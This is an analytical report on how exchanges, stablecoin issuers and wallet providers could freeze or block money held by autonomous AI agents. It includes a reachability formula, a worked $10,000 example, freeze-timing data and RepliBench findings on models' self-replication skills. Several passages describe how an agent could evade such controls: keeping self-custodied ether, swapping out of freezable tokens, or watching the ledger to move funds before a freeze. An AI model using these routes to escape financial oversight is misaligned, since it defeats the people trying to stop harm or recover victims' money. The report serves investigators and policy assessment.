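If an agent needs to convert its coins to ordinary money, the exchange can do more to control them than anyone else involved. Once the coins, including any ether and bitcoin, are in the exchange's wallet, it can refuse to sell them, hold them while it asks questions, or hand them over under a court order.

According to FATF, the weak spot in this control is that holders can sell stablecoins to informal brokers or to strangers on a trading platform, some of whom check nobody's identity, instead of redeeming them with the issuer. FATF finds that criminals commonly use unlicensed brokers for the last step into cash. Smart contracts that exchange one token for another leave a different gap, because they let holders change assets but don't pay out ordinary money. Only 44 of 142 countries told FATF that their measures cover these contracts, and two had licensed or registered one.

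An exchange checks identity when the money arrives, which may be months after whatever the agent did wrong. By then the holder may have spent part of it directly, so the check on the way out applies only to what is left.

### How AI models do on identity checks

An AI agent could in principle try to pass an identity check without a person's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, included this in RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to new computers. When it published the tests in 2025, models still struggled with identity checks.

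Scores on the whole set have since risen. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report has no separate score for identity checks. The five best models tested did better at getting money and computing power than at the later steps of copying themselves and staying in place. Identity checks belong with the earlier steps, but they could be among the harder tasks in that group.

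These figures overstate the danger in one way, since the tasks are simpler than the real ones. A model would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. The institute judged success in real conditions unlikely and found no evidence that models try to replicate on their own initiative. But the figures may understate the current danger, because they cover models released up to October 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

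Exchanges also face people who use AI. FATF's July update describes thieves who posed as recruiters, using invented profiles and deepfake video interviews. They persuaded job seekers to install malware or give access to their wallets, and stole more than $1 million. The deepfakes didn't have to pass an exchange's identity check, so the case is only indirect evidence that a live video call has become weaker proof of who is on the other end. FATF wants supervisors to consider whether firms have controls against deepfakes and synthetic identities.

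For now, a willing person with genuine documents is a more likely explanation for an agent's exchange account than a forged identity.

### The person who opens the account

Since an agent has no legal identity to verify, a person or company has to open the account and let the agent use it. Many people already do this with trading software, and exchanges provide access for it. In its report, the institute also found a growing supply of tools for this. It classified more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and financial services, and a rising share of new ones let the AI carry out transactions, such as transferring assets. The institute didn't test the publishers' claims, so some of those tools may not work as advertised.

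The authorities can question, sue or prosecute the verified person, and they can order the exchange to block the account and everything in it. Whether that person can help them recover money already in the agent's own wallet depends on who holds the key.

| Who has the agent's key | What the account holder can do under a court order |
|---|---|
| A wallet provider | Revoke the agent's access and return the money |
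| A person who approves each transaction | Refuse further payments; return the money if they are that person |
| The agent's program, which can read it | Return the money if they kept a copy of the key |
| Sealed hardware | Stop paying for the machine; return money only if the code allows it |

A court can punish someone who refuses to hand over crypto, but it can't make them use a key they don't have. If the agent's key is sealed, identifying the owner may lead to a conviction or compensation from the owner's other assets, but the agent's ether stays where it is.

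The customer named on an exchange account doesn't always control it. In June 2025 Spanish police, with help from Europol and other countries, broke up a network accused of laundering about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims of an investment fraud. The network had moved money through exchange accounts in different people's names. If an AI agent uses an account in the name of someone who doesn't control it, the exchange's records identify a person who may know very little about the agent.

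Exchanges can sometimes notice suspicious activity from how customers behave after the identity check. An Indian exchange found a group of customers who only deposited USDT, sold it immediately and withdrew rupees. Their internet addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. The exchange contacted 21 of them, who said they worked there in construction or restaurants. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that people working in scam centres were sending their wages home. Every account belonged to a real customer, and the exchange found the pattern only because it kept monitoring the accounts after checking the customers' documents.

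Spotting an agent in the same way would be harder, because many customers legally use software that trades all day from a data centre. An exchange could more usefully ask customers whether an AI system operates the account, who can switch the system off and which outside wallets it controls. The answers would give investigators a link between a person and an agent's address before anything went wrong.

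### The privacy objection

The travel rule links names to blockchain addresses. Anyone who learns who owns an address can look up every payment it has ever made and every future one, whereas a bank account number doesn't reveal even the balance. EU exchanges have to share this link with other firms even for very small transfers, along with details such as a home address or date of birth. Any of those firms can lose the data. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customers' personal information.

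The Swiss crypto broker Bity has been fighting its country's rule on proof of ownership in court since July 2023, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

Defenders reply that banks have collected and passed on customer details for decades, and that crypto users don't have to make theirs public. Firms send the data privately and must follow EU data protection law. People can still pay each other directly without identifying themselves. An investigator who finds stolen money at an address has few other ways to learn who controls it.

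This reply is strongest for the identity check at account opening, which gives investigators a name they can request when they have a reason. It is weaker for the duty to send full details with every small transfer. The EU requires less information for small bank transfers, and attaching a customer's date of birth to a €5 payment doesn't make criminals easier to find. Many countries also aren't enforcing the travel rule yet, so customers there are giving up some privacy for a benefit they may not be getting.

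A stricter approach would identify every holder of a token. According to FATF, a Swiss financial institution plans to issue a stablecoin that only wallets on an approved list can use, with banks or crypto firms verifying each wallet's owner. An agent could hold that token only if a verified person or company registered its wallet. FATF acknowledges that such lists may drive away people who don't want to identify themselves for privacy reasons. Those people could choose a different stablecoin, as could anyone running an agent.

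Hong Kong's regulator has been looking at technical compromises, including digital identities that don't depend on one central database. These could let a wallet prove that a bank has verified its owner without showing the other party the owner's name. That would address much of the concern about leaks, since fewer firms would store the details. Investigators would still need a way to get the name from the bank under a court order, and people who distrust the authorities would object to that access.

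## Estimating how much of an agent's holdings could be reached

Different parties can block different assets, so an assessor has to estimate how much of each asset in an agent's holdings could be reached and add up the amounts.

### The formula

For each asset, the assessor multiplies four numbers:

reachable part = *s* × *a* × *b* × *t*

- *s* is the asset's share of the holding, by value.
- *a* is the chance that someone attributes the address to the agent.
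- *b* is 1 if some outside party can block the asset and may lawfully do so, and 0 if not.
- *t* is the chance that the block takes effect before the money moves, once someone has attributed the address.

The reachable share is the sum of these products. The assessor should estimate *a* and *t* together, because an address that takes investigators months to find will usually have a low *t* as well.

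*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* points out that agents often hold stablecoins indirectly rather than at their own address, for example as collateral for a loan or as part of a shared pool. An issuer could freeze these only at the address of the program that holds them, which would also freeze other people's money, so *b* is 0 for them in nearly every realistic case.

The formula gives the amount outsiders could block, but in practice they will block less. Circle generally waits for a legal order before freezing USDC, so if nobody seeks one over a small loss, the USDC stays unfrozen.

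### A $10,000 holding

Suppose an agent has $7,000 in USDC and $2,000 in ether at an address whose key the agent's program can read, and $1,000 in an exchange account under a verified person's name. In this example, the exchange account is fully reachable.

| Asset | Value | Blocked if the address is known and the chance of acting in time is 94% | Blocked if both chances are 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
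| USDC | $7,000 | $6,580 | $1,750 |
| Ether | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Exchange account | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $7,580 (76%) | $2,750 (27.5%) |

If the agent kept all $10,000 in ether in its own wallet, the reachable share would be zero, however well known the address was.

These totals are averages over many similar cases. In any single case, outsiders block $8,000 if Circle freezes the address in time and $1,000 if it doesn't. The 27.5% reflects a one in four chance that Circle acts in time. Anyone planning for the worst case should assume that only $1,000 will be blocked.

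### Where the inputs come from

An input counts as measured here if anyone can check it for the asset in question, borrowed if it was measured for something similar, and assumed if it was chosen for the example.

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of USDC, ether and exchange account | 70%, 20%, 10% | Assumed |
| Chance of attribution | 100% or 50% | Assumed |
| Whether anyone can block USDC | 1 | Measured: Circle's power is in the token's public code |
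| Whether anyone can block ether | 0 | Measured, apart from rare emergency powers |
| Chance of acting in time, known address | 94% | Borrowed from Tether |
| Chance of acting in time, uncertain case | 50% | Assumed |
| Reachability of the exchange account | 100% | Assumed |

The 94% comes from BlockSec's count of 8,310 cases. In 449 of them, the target moved money between Tether proposing the freeze and carrying it out. That leaves 94.6% in which the target moved nothing during that time, which the example rounds down.

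The figure is probably too high even for Tether, because many of the 8,310 wallets had nothing left to move. About a third of the addresses Tether froze in 2025 were empty. If the same share applies to the whole period, the escape rate among wallets with money in them was nearer 8%, which would lower *t* only to about 92%.

When the clock starts matters much more. BlockSec starts it once Tether has found the address and decided to act. According to the firm's report on 2025, 54% of blacklisted addresses had moved most of their funds before enforcement reached them, which gives some support to the 50% assumed in the uncertain case. After the Binance theft, issuers froze about 80% of the stolen stablecoins, with the clock starting at the theft itself.

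Bitquery measures the time to a freeze from an address's first incoming payment. When Tether froze an address within a week of that payment, 59% of the money it had received was still there on Ethereum and 28% on Tron. These figures count ordinary spending as money that escaped the freeze, so they can be used to estimate how much of everything an agent ever received could be blocked, but they are too low for estimating the share of its current balance.

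All of these figures except the Binance one describe Tether alone, and an agent that uses x402 most likely holds Circle's token. Tether's figures stand in for Circle's because BlockSec's study of delays doesn't cover Circle, which could be slower or faster. By AMLBot's count, Tether froze between six and seven addresses a day from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze about one every three days. Circle probably takes longer to start a freeze because it freezes so rarely, and mostly on legal orders. But the 449 escapes happened because Tether publishes its proposals, and if Circle freezes an address in a single step, its targets get no warning. After the Binance theft, Circle was only three minutes behind Tether.

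### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the 76% case.

| Change | Reachable share |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Chance of acting in time 80%, as in the Binance theft | 66% |
| Chance of acting in time 59%, as on Ethereum within a week | 51% |
| Chance of acting in time 28%, as on Tron within a week | 30% |
| Chance of attribution 50% | 43% |
| Chance of attribution 10% | 17% |
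| USDC and ether shares swapped | 29% |
| Exchange account's money held as ether | 66% |

The mix of assets limits how much outsiders can reach. If 20% of the holdings are in self-custodied ether, outsiders can reach at most 80%. How much of that 80% they reach depends on the chance that they find the address (*a*) and the chance that they act in time (*t*). These chances multiply, so raising one helps little if the other is low. If *a* is 10%, raising *t* from 50% to 94% adds only three percentage points to the expected share reached.

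The effect of what the wallet contains also depends on how good the outsiders are. Moving $1,000 from USDC to ether lowers the reachable share by 9.4 percentage points in the 76% case but by only 2.5 in the 27.5% case. The estimate for an agent that nobody is watching therefore depends little on what its wallet contains.

Anyone who knows an agent's address can look up its balances, so the composition of its holdings is easy to check. Researchers have measured timing, but for a different company from the one relevant here. No published measurement gives the chance that someone will link an address to the agent, so this input adds the most uncertainty to the estimate.

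### How an agent's address becomes known

An agent that pays through x402 reveals its wallet address to every seller it pays. If it cheats someone in a transaction, the victim has the address, so *a* is close to 1 for a freeze request. If the agent causes harm without paying anyone, for instance by breaking into a server, the damage itself does not reveal its wallet address.

The seller also learns what the payment was for. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment request includes the item's web address, a description and a reason, all sent in readable form to the seller and the facilitator. The paper describes this as a privacy leak and proposes filtering out personal details. An investigator could use the same text to connect an address with a task, which the blockchain doesn't show. A single facilitator relays most of the payments on Base, so it may have seen the text for most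 of them, but it and the sellers may not keep that text.

Where a wallet's first funds came from also bears on the estimate. Bitquery found that most of the money in the wallets Tether froze had started at a licensed exchange, and that six of Binance's payout wallets each funded around 1,400 addresses that Tether later froze. Binance knows who requested each withdrawal. But this sample includes only addresses that somebody had already found, and exchange funding may be one reason they were easy to find. The wallets of agents paid by strangers could have quite different funding sources.

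Ling and colleagues describe three wallets that made 27 million payments to themselves. The wallets got their first money from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, and all three made their last payment within the same two seconds. Given their funding and timing, one operator almost certainly ran them, and the exchanges probably know who withdrew the money.

This changes the $10,000 example. If the agent ever moved money between its wallet and the exchange account, the exchange has a record linking the two. Investigators who know about the account can then find the wallet, so *a* is close to 1. The 50% value for *a* fits only if no money has passed between them or if investigators haven't found the account, in which case the $1,000 in it isn't fully reachable. If the account also has a 50% chance of being found, the total falls from 27.5% to 22.5%.

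The agent's suppliers also have records. A wallet provider knows which customer each address belongs to, and a hosting company knows who pays for the machine. The company behind the agent's language model may have received the wallet address in the agent's instructions. Investigators need a legal request to see these records, which may take months if the company is abroad, and *t* falls during that time.

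### How well analysts label small, new addresses

Analytics firms sell large collections of address labels. BlockSec advertises more than 400 million labelled addresses on over 20 blockchains, but that total doesn't show how many belong to new wallets holding a few thousand dollars.

Bitquery's results suggest that label coverage is thin even where it should be good. When it traced money leaving addresses that Tether had caught quickly, it could identify the recipients of about 40% of that money on Ethereum and under 25% on Tron. Other firms may have better labels, but analysts had more reason to trace this money, which came from wallets Tether had singled out, than to trace an unknown agent's payments.

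The gap is wider for x402. Of the 491,587 addresses that paid through it on Base, 457,400 (93%) made payments that Ling and colleagues couldn't place in any linked group. They could name the two largest groups, which account for 45% of all payments, because the operators advertise their receiving addresses under their own web domains. The many small payers are harder to identify than large operators that want customers.

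The public register of agents is of limited help in identifying who received a payment. Xiong and colleagues found only one situation in which a payment can be clearly traced to a registered agent, namely when the money goes directly to a wallet that exactly one agent has declared as its own. Agents can share a wallet, and some receive their money through an escrow contract that holds payments for many agents. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment as proof, 668 led to the same escrow address.

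Tether does freeze small balances. In 2025 it froze 330 addresses that held between $1,000 and $10,000, with an average of about $4,800 each. The $7,000 in the example is in that range, but the median balance in Bitquery's count was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron, so the agent's wallet would be small by comparison. The 330 freezes can't be used to estimate the probability that a wallet of this size would be frozen for misconduct, because nobody knows how many such wallets had done something that would have justified a freeze.

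Investigators could raise *a* by accepting weaker evidence, but this could harm other people. For example, they could treat all wallets with the same first funder as one agent's. If that funder is a company that runs wallets for unrelated customers, freezing them all would block many other people's money. Daodu reports that some of the wallets frozen after the Binance theft didn't belong to the thieves.

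### If a wallet company keeps the key

If a provider holds the key, it can refuse to sign transfers of ether as well as USDC, so *b* is 1 for every asset. The provider also knows the address, and its refusal comes before the transfer. If *a* and *t* are both 1, the whole $10,000 is reachable.

In practice slightly less of the holding can be reached, because most owners let the agent make small payments without asking. Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, describe a wallet that splits the key into shares. Signing takes one more share than the automated programs hold together, so they can't move the main balance without a person. The programs can spend a separate allowance on routine purchases, but refilling it also requires a person. If the allowance is $500 and the agent spends it all before anyone objects, 95% of a $10,000 holding is still reachable.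 *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends similar limits, along with labels that auditors can read. The labels would make the agent's address easier to attribute.

This result depends on someone telling the provider, or on the provider noticing on its own. If the owner doesn't care or is the culprit, and outsiders again have a 50% chance of finding the address and a 50% chance of acting in time, the provider could block a quarter of the wallet's $9,000 on average. The reachable share would then be 32.5%, only five percentage points more than with a key the agent can read. Most of the gain from a provider-held key depends on a company or owner who watches the wallet and wants to intervene.

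### Blocked money and a stopped agent

Blocking 76% of an agent's money doesn't reduce its activity by the same share. In the example, the $2,000 in ether would pay for about three years' rent on EigenCloud's smallest machine with secure hardware, not counting the cost of a language model. The agent may also keep earning at other addresses that the freeze doesn't cover.

An agent can also lose the ability to spend holdings that these controls can't reach. If its program pays only in USDC, it can't buy anything once Circle blocks its address, even though its ether is untouched. If nobody else has the key, an operator can stop all the agent's spending by shutting down its servers, but this doesn't change the reachable share.

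An assessor should therefore estimate both how much money outsiders could block and how much spending they could prevent. A victim seeking compensation needs the first estimate. The second matters more to an authority trying to stop ongoing harm, and the most effective step may be to contact the agent's hosting company.

### Are agents easy to stop?

The same facts could mean that agents are easy to stop because they depend on stablecoins, or that the controls stop only agents that don't try to evade them.

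The argument that agents are easy to stop starts with how they pay. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* calls stablecoins a "hidden dependency" because developers set agents' budgets and loss limits in dollars and assume a dollar token will be available. The survey discusses the risk that a token loses its value, but a freeze by the issuer would disrupt the same plans. Airre and Lijour add that facilitators can check payments against sanctions lists without any change to the agent. The largest facilitator on Base relays 64% of x402 payments there, and the largest on Solana relays 68%, so a few companies could apply such checks to most of the traffic.

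This evidence covers payments, so we can infer little from it about savings. The dependence was also partly technical. According to Airre and Lijour, early versions of x402 on Ethereum-type networks couldn't handle USDT or DAI, but newer specifications accept many more tokens. An agent that pays in DAI still depends on a stablecoin, but one that no issuer can block.

The main evidence for "only those who stay" is that the Binance and Bybit thieves kept nearly all the ether they took or bought. Truth Terminal's holdings, which Marino and Juels put at more than $1 million, were in a joke token that neither Circle nor Tether could freeze.

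But the thieves were people with days of preparation, and Truth Terminal didn't hold the token to escape a freeze, so neither case shows an agent moving its own savings out of an issuer's reach. BlockSec's 94% is also weak evidence about agents, because most holders in that population did nothing during the delay. Software that constantly checked the public ledger might escape more often, which would make *t* lower for agents than for people.

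Moving out of USDC has costs too. Ether traded at roughly $2,300 on the day of the Binance theft and at $1,579 in early December, so an agent that swapped its $7,000 of USDC that day would have lost about $2,200 in five weeks. It would also have to swap some of the ether back whenever it wanted to buy from a seller that takes only USDC. These costs discourage an agent that is trying to pay its bills, though probably not one whose operator expects a freeze.

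The two views are more compatible than they seem, because they describe different agents. When a company keeps the key, nearly all of an agent's holdings can be reached whether they are in USDC or ether, so dependence on stablecoins makes little difference. It matters most for agents that can sign by themselves, but those agents could also switch to another asset. "Easy to stop" is probably right about most agents on sale today, but mainly because a company keeps their keys. For an agent with its own key, the 76% is a fair estimate only as long as neither the agent nor its operator expects a freeze.

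A survey of what agents' wallets hold and who keeps the keys would help determine how many agents of each kind there are. The addresses are public, but researchers would first have to identify which ones belong to agents.
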